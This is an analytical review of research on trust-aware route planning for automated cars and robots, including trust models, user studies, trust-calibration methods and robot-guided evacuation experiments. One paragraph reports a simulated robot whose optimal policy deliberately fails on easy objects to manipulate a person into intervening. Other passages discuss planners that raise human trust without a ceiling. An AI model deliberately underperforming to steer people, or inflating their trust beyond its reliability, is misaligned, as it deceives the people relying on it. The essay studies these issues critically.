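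In the survey afterwards, drivers on the trust-aware route were more confident of arriving safely, had fewer concerns, and found the route easier and closer to how they would like to drive. They also rated the car as more reliable and easier to take over. Both groups were roughly neutral on whether the route was dangerous. The paper shows these answers as plots without significance tests. The difference in how easy drivers found taking over is a little suspect because both groups used the same two buttons, and a pleasant start may have led people to rate everything more generously.

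### The same idea with a robot arm

Sheng and colleagues say that earlier POMDP models of trust inspired their method, and one is very close to it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person decided at each object whether to step in. The formulas for trust updates and takeovers have the same form as those for the car. The wine glass is worth 3 points if the robot succeeds and −9 if it drops it, the same values as for the pedestrian.

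The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last, while the baseline robot went for the glass first. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes it slightly better to collect large rewards early if trust doesn't matter, so the baseline's order did not come from a tie. People stepped in for the glass 31% less often with the trust-aware robot in an online test with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a laboratory test with 20. These results make the finding from the 22 drivers more believable, though the evidence for including trust in the takeover model was much weaker here, since doing so improved the log-likelihood only from −156.40 to −153.37.

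Chen and colleagues also collected data on failures, and found that trust fell further after a failure if it had been high beforehand. They then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten and can fail on purpose. Its best policy was to use the can to test the person's trust and, if the person seemed too trusting, to fail deliberately with the bottles so that the person would step in for the glass. A policy that maximised trust scored worse, averaging −1.65 against −1.36. No one tried this on real people. The route planner could not have produced a similar policy from its data, in which the car always succeeds.

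### Trading distance for trust

Drivers usually care about more than takeovers. In the journal version, Sheng and colleagues therefore added distances to the map and looked for Pareto-optimal routes, meaning those where no goal can be improved without making another worse. They paired two measures of trust, the average along the route and the level on arrival, with distance, energy use and user satisfaction. They gave the two goals in each pair weights adding up to 1, varied the weights in steps of 0.01, and solved the planning problem each time with PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models. They have put the model files online.

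For distance against trust at the destination, they describe three of the results:

| Weight on distance | Weight on trust | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A-C-E-I-K |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A-B-E-I-K |
| 0 | 1 | A-D-F-H-K |

The first route is the shortest, but it starts with the pedestrian on the road from A to C. The compromise goes through B instead and is otherwise identical. The third is longer and gives the highest expected trust on arrival. It starts with the same truck as the trust-aware route from the simulator, but ends with another truck, on the road from H to K, instead of the pedestrian. The best route for preventing takeovers is therefore different from the best route for high trust on arrival.

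Distance and trust are in different units, so giving them equal weights does not make them matter equally. Measuring the roads in miles instead of tens of miles would make the same weights favour shorter routes. The energy results also depend on the assumption that manual driving uses energy at 1.25 times the rate of automated driving, which favours routes with fewer takeovers. These routes are also predictions of the model, since the simulator test covered only the original two.

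Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that three types of incident and a small map are a limited test. They point out that their first solver can handle problems with about 100,000 states, so the harder part of scaling up is collecting data from people, because each new type of incident needs another user study and each new set of routes needs another experiment.

### One model for every driver

Another limitation is that Sheng and colleagues fitted a single rule for updating trust to all 100 participants. The planner can use a takeover as evidence that a driver's trust is low, but it cannot identify a driver whose trust changes unusually slowly.

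One solution is to sort people into groups and fit a model to each. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), Liu, Akash and colleagues showed online participants a simulated car crossing ten intersections, sometimes braking late and hard. They split 138 participants into a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36, whose trust started lower and fell faster after bad braking. Using a separate model for each group cut the error in predicting trust by 31% and improved a standard score for predicting takeovers (F1) by 22%. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style helped far less and sometimes made the predictions worse.

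Those gains were measured with cross-validation, which the route-planning study lacks, but they are probably overstated. Liu and colleagues grouped people using trust ratings and takeovers from the whole drive, including the ones the models then had to predict. A real car would have to assign a new driver to a group after a few intersections, and would sometimes choose the wrong one.

Other researchers find three groups. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) distinguishes "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the machine's performance and stabilizes, from "disbelievers", whose trust stays low, and "oscillators", whose trust swings widely. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reports the same three groups. Chung and Yang (2024) also find them in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*.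 Of the 130 people in their study who worked with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators.

Knowing a driver's group before the first trip would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven traits, including neuroticism and expectations of automation, and were right for 70% of the people set aside for testing. But 91 of the 130 people, also 70%, were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that group every time would do about as well overall. The traits are useful only if they identify the other two groups, and a test set of about 26 contains very few people from those groups. Watching how someone's trust responds is probably a better guide. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) takes that approach by fitting a model to each person's responses, grouping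 similar people, and using the group's typical response to estimate an individual's trust.

These differences determine which drivers benefit from the trust-aware route. A disbeliever's trust would hardly rise after an oncoming truck and an empty road, so they would probably take over for the pedestrian wherever it came. A very confident driver would leave the car in charge on either route. For both, the trust-free planner's assumption of a fixed belief is nearly right, and the two routes are about equally good. The trust-aware route helps people in between, whose trust starts low enough to cause a takeover but can rise enough within three roads to prevent one. A planner could treat the driver's group as a hidden quantity, like trust, and update its estimate of both after every incident.

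## Trust requirements in planning, and whether they calibrate trust

The 2021 route planner tracks trust only because it affects takeovers, which are penalized. Yu and colleagues made trust part of the task, so a drive fails if the driver doesn't trust the car enough at the end. In their example, a car on a map of 12 junctions, labelled A to L, has to visit G, J and L in that order. It must never let trust fall below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it must reach L with at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or 7.

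### From a requirement to a route

Yu and colleagues write this requirement in a temporal logic that covers both the car's location and the planner's belief state. Statements about location, such as "the car is at G", are true or false, while statements about the belief state set a condition on a probability, such as "the probability that trust is 6 or 7 is above 0.5". The logic joins these statements with "and", "or", "not", "next", "until" and "eventually". It has no "always", because it covers only tasks that a finite drive can complete. A minimum level of trust must therefore be written as "trust is not low until the task is done".

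A program then translates the formula into an automaton, which works like a checklist. In the example, the first item is reaching G, the second is reaching J, and the third is being at L with high trust.

Next, the method combines the checklist with the POMDP. Each combined state records the car's position, the planner's estimate of trust, and how much of the checklist is complete. Yu and colleagues prove that the best chance of meeting the requirement equals the best chance of reaching a state where the checklist is complete.

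Arriving at L counts as success under only some beliefs about trust, so Yu and colleagues couldn't use a standard POMDP solver, which handles a goal such as "reach L" by giving a reward of 1 for getting there. They instead adapted point-based value iteration, which works on a sample of belief states rather than all of them. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the chance of success from each one. The upper bound starts at 1 everywhere, and the lower bound starts at 0 except where the checklist is complete. The search then works backwards from success. If one road leads to success with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another between 0.3 and 0.5, the planner can ignore the second. The search stops when the two bounds for the start of the drive are within 0.01 of each other.

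The paper's formula for updating the belief state averages over everything the car might observe, when it should use what the car did observe. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the probability of high trust rose from 50% to 86% when the driver left the car in charge, and fell to 20% when the driver took over. The averaged formula would give 53% in both cases (if a takeover doesn't itself change trust), so the car would learn nothing from the driver's behaviour. This is probably an error in the paper and not in the software. With the averaged formula, every drive along a given route would end with the same belief, and the chance of success would be 0 or 1, but Yu and colleagues computed chances in between.

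### The missing floor

The requirement itself has a more serious problem. With junction names in place of the paper's symbols, it reads:

$$\neg\text{LOW}\ \mathsf{U}\ \Diamond\bigl(G \wedge \Diamond(J \wedge \Diamond(L \wedge \text{HIGH}))\bigr)$$

Here $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The formula allows trust to be low before the task is complete, although it looks as if it forbids this. The right-hand side begins with "eventually", and "the car will eventually visit G, then J, then L" is already true at the start of any drive that goes on to do so. The "until" condition therefore ends before the car has moved. A driver's trust could fall to 1 between G and J and recover by L, and the drive would still satisfy the formula. In general, "not low until eventually X" is logically equivalent to "eventually X".

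To enforce the floor, the formula has to repeat it at each stage:

$$\neg\text{LOW}\ \mathsf{U}\ \Bigl(G \wedge \bigl(\neg\text{LOW}\ \mathsf{U}\ (J \wedge (\neg\text{LOW}\ \mathsf{U}\ (L \wedge \text{HIGH})))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Now trust must not be low before G, between G and J, or between J and L.

Even this version would have no effect under the paper's definition of low trust. As printed, LOW is true only when the probability that trust is at its lowest level, 1, exceeds 1, which is impossible. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, LOW would be true whenever the planner assigns that level a probability above 10%. The software may have used better definitions, but as printed, the only working requirement on trust is the one on arrival.

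### The experiment with 21 drivers

Yu and colleagues tested the planner on 21 people from the university, using a driving simulator that doesn't move. One task was the one above, starting from A, and the other started from H and visited B, K and E. For each task, each person drove a trust-aware route and a trust-free route, which was the shortest one, in an order that varied between people. Drivers could take over at any incident and recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The planner's trust model came from the 100-person online study.

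| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 0.8357 | 0.7288 |
| Observed successes | 18 of 21 (0.857) | 17 of 21 (0.810) |

Yu and colleagues say these results validate the approach because more drives succeeded than predicted. The results are consistent with the predictions, but also with quite different ones. For the first task, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 64% to 97%.

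Over both tasks, the researchers report a success rate of 0.85 for trust-aware routes and 0.775 for trust-free ones, with mean trust of 4.60 and 4.39. Their table lists 18 and 17 successes for trust-aware routes, which is 35 out of 42, or 0.83 rather than 0.85. The reported rates equal 34 and 31 out of 40, so they may have left out one driver. They report no significance test. If there were 40 routes of each kind, the trust-aware planner had three more successes, and the lowest p-value a paired test could give is 0.25, which would require that no driver failed on a trust-aware route and succeeded on the matching trust-free one.

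The trust-aware routes may also have been longer. The planner isn't penalized for distance, so it can take the driver past extra incidents until its estimate of trust is high enough. Yu and colleagues report no route lengths, but they had the car switch to the shortest route if it hadn't arrived after 20 junctions, which suggests they expected some long detours. If the trust-aware drives were longer, the extra 0.2 points of trust could come from more time watching the car succeed rather than from a better choice of roads. An equally long route chosen at random would have been a fairer comparison.

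It is also unclear how well "success" reflects the drivers' own trust. The requirement on arrival applies to the planner's estimate, and a 51% probability that trust is at least 6 satisfies it. If the estimates were accurate and were all 51%, nearly half of the drivers in successful drives would have trust below 6. The mean rating of 4.60 doesn't show whether trust had reached 6 on arrival, because it could have been lower early in a drive. The drivers' ratings on arrival would show how often the planner was right.

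Yu and colleagues also make three observations about how trust changed:

- Watching the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise trust.
- Drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time found it hard to regain.
- Handling an incident early can help. Some participants said they might have trusted the car more if it had braked sooner for pedestrians.

The first observation fits the trust model, in which repeated successes can bring trust to a plateau. The second is harder to fit, because the model predicts the next level of trust from the current one and does not account for how long trust has been low. A long spell of low trust may itself be harmful, or the drivers who have one may be people who rarely trust machines. The third observation suggests a solution that a route planner cannot provide, because the planner chooses the roads and does not control the brakes.

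### What a ceiling on trust would look like

Both requirements in the example set a minimum for trust but no maximum. This is harmless if the car never fails, because every increase in trust then brings the driver closer to calibration. Yu and colleagues' model allows the car to fail, but the online study it is based on showed only successes.

With a less reliable car, the same requirement could require drivers to overtrust it. Suppose the car stops properly for 70% of pedestrians. Under the made-up coefficients used earlier to turn trust ratings into beliefs, a driver who correctly puts the chance of a proper stop at 70% has a trust rating of about 3.5, while a driver with a rating of 6 puts it at 96%. The planner would count only the second driver as a success.

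The logic could express a ceiling without any new operators. If $W$ stands for the roads where the car is unreliable, the planner could replace $\neg\text{LOW}$ in the repaired formula with

$$\neg\text{LOW} \wedge (\neg W \vee \neg\text{HIGH})$$

where $\vee$ means "or". Trust must then never be low, and must not be high on a road where the car is weak. The harder problem is giving the planner a way to lower trust. The planner can avoid those roads or, with suitable data, first take the driver past a harmless incident that the car handles badly. A warning would often be simpler and more honest, but would have to be among the planner's actions.

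A test of calibration also needs a car that sometimes fails. A simulator could use late, hard braking as the failure, as Liu and colleagues did, which avoids showing a crash. Researchers could then count takeovers separately for incidents the car would have handled and those it would not have. A planner that only raises trust would reduce both kinds of takeover, while one that calibrates trust would reduce only the unnecessary ones.

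Chen and colleagues simulated an unreliable robot arm and found that maximising trust led to a worse score, which gives some support to the case for a ceiling on trust.

### Methods that measure the gap

Some recent methods from other groups do treat overtrust as an error. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates how much the user trusts it and how much it deserves that trust, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the chatbot shows a warning and changes its next answer. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, it would respond to overtrust if the user's trust were 0.8 and the deserved trust were 0.5.

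The user's side of the estimate relies mostly on whether people accept the chatbot's answers, and gives their own ratings a weight of only about 15%. The machine's side is weaker because a human observer judges whether evidence about the chatbot is good or bad and how serious it is, so the system does not measure its own reliability. This side might be stronger for a car, because engineers can count how often the car handles each type of incident.

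Ding and colleagues ran the chatbot for 144 steps over 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their design used explanations to reduce overtrust, but in the logs, correcting the chatbot appeared to work better. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases observed, though this is a small sample and the study wasn't designed to test cause and effect. The gap can be closed in two ways. When a driver trusts a car too much in the rain, engineers can try to lower the driver's trust or make the car perform better in the rain.

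Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid estimating trust at all. They measure miscalibration as the reward that a team of people and machines loses by following the wrong opinions:

$$T = \sum_t R(o_t^*) - \sum_t r(o_t)$$

The first sum is the reward from following the best opinion $o_t^*$ at each step, and the second is the reward the team received. A learning algorithm estimates the best opinion from the situation and marks each team member's advice as worth trusting or not. On three existing datasets, following these marks would have increased rewards by 10% to 38%. No one used the system while making decisions, so the gains are calculated as if people had followed its advice.

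By this measure, a driver who trusted the car blindly throughout the route-planning experiment would have been perfectly calibrated, because the car never failed.

The measure also has a weakness for Feng's purposes, because it would count points lost through distraction or a slow reaction as miscalibrated trust.

### Following a machine after it fails

Experiments with robots in emergencies suggest that seeing a car fail may not correct a driver's overtrust without special planning. A Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes a virtual-reality study by researchers at the University of California, Merced, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. About 300 students followed a guide robot through a virtual copy of a real laboratory. The robot went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. Then a simulated fire or shooting began, and the robot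 told the students to follow it. In the fire, a device worn around the neck gave off the smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air.

Overall, 59% of participants walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the danger. The rate was 69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a less humanlike one. People who already liked robots were more likely to follow the robot. When it lost power and stopped giving directions, everyone fled or hid, so they evidently could find safety and were willing to seek it.

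Most people followed the robot despite two admitted errors, but 홍 gives no rate for a robot that made no mistakes, so it is unclear whether the errors had any effect. Following is also imperfect evidence of trust. The researchers suggest that stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay with others, so someone might follow a robot whose judgement they doubt. Students in an experiment may also assume they are supposed to follow the robot.

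The result also holds beyond one laboratory and outside virtual reality. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports an earlier mock fire in a real building, where people followed a physical robot even after it had proved unreliable. Some followed it after the researchers told them it had broken down. A later preregistered study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, compared a physical evacuation with a virtual copy and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and trust in both.

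By contrast, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. The two findings are compatible because people have time to notice errors and think about them in a conversation, but not in a fire. An urgent takeover is more like the fire, so a driver who has watched the car brake late may report lower trust afterwards and still leave it in charge at the next crossing.

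Feng's planners predict takeovers from trust. If people keep relying on a machine after their trust has fallen, a planner could lower estimated trust to the right level without the person taking over when needed. A test that includes failures would therefore have to measure trust and takeovers separately.

### What the explanation studies measured

Explanations might also calibrate trust, because they can show people where a machine is weak before it fails. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Feng tested explanations of how a team of robots divides up search-and-rescue work. The explanations were charts of which robots complete which tasks and in what order, and written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?"

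An existing method for writing such answers tends to include irrelevant facts about fires and obstacles, and can leave out that the drone needs a ground robot to help. The new method keeps only the robots and conditions that matter for the task. Boggess, Kraus and Feng compared the charts with animations, and the new written answers with those from the existing method, in a study of 116 people:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Comparison | Correct answers |
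|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 1.8 of 2 | Animation | 0.9 of 2 |
| New written answer | 5.2 of 6 | Existing method | 2.3 of 6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The tests appear to treat answers as independent even though each person gave several, but differences this large would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this.

Participants also rated the explanations on seven qualities, one of which the paper calls "trust". For this quality, they rated the statement that the explanations "let me know how trustworthy the robot team is". Someone could agree strongly because an explanation revealed that the robots were unreliable. The rating therefore measures whether people feel informed about trustworthiness, which is closer to the aim of calibration than a plain trust rating. But the study did not compare people's opinions of the robots with how often the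 robots succeeded, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

People's ratings did not always reflect how much they learned. They rated the new written answers higher than the old ones on all seven qualities. With the charts, they gave twice as many correct answers as with the animations, but they did not rate the charts higher on understanding, reliability or trust.

Feng's later study of LLM-based planners did ask people how much they trusted the machine. Explanations improved their judgement of the plans but did not change their trust. In both studies, the researchers decided in advance which explanation each person would see. To use explanations as the "runtime control signals" Feng describes, a machine would have to use its estimate of the person's trust and its own record of failures to choose when to give an explanation and what to include.
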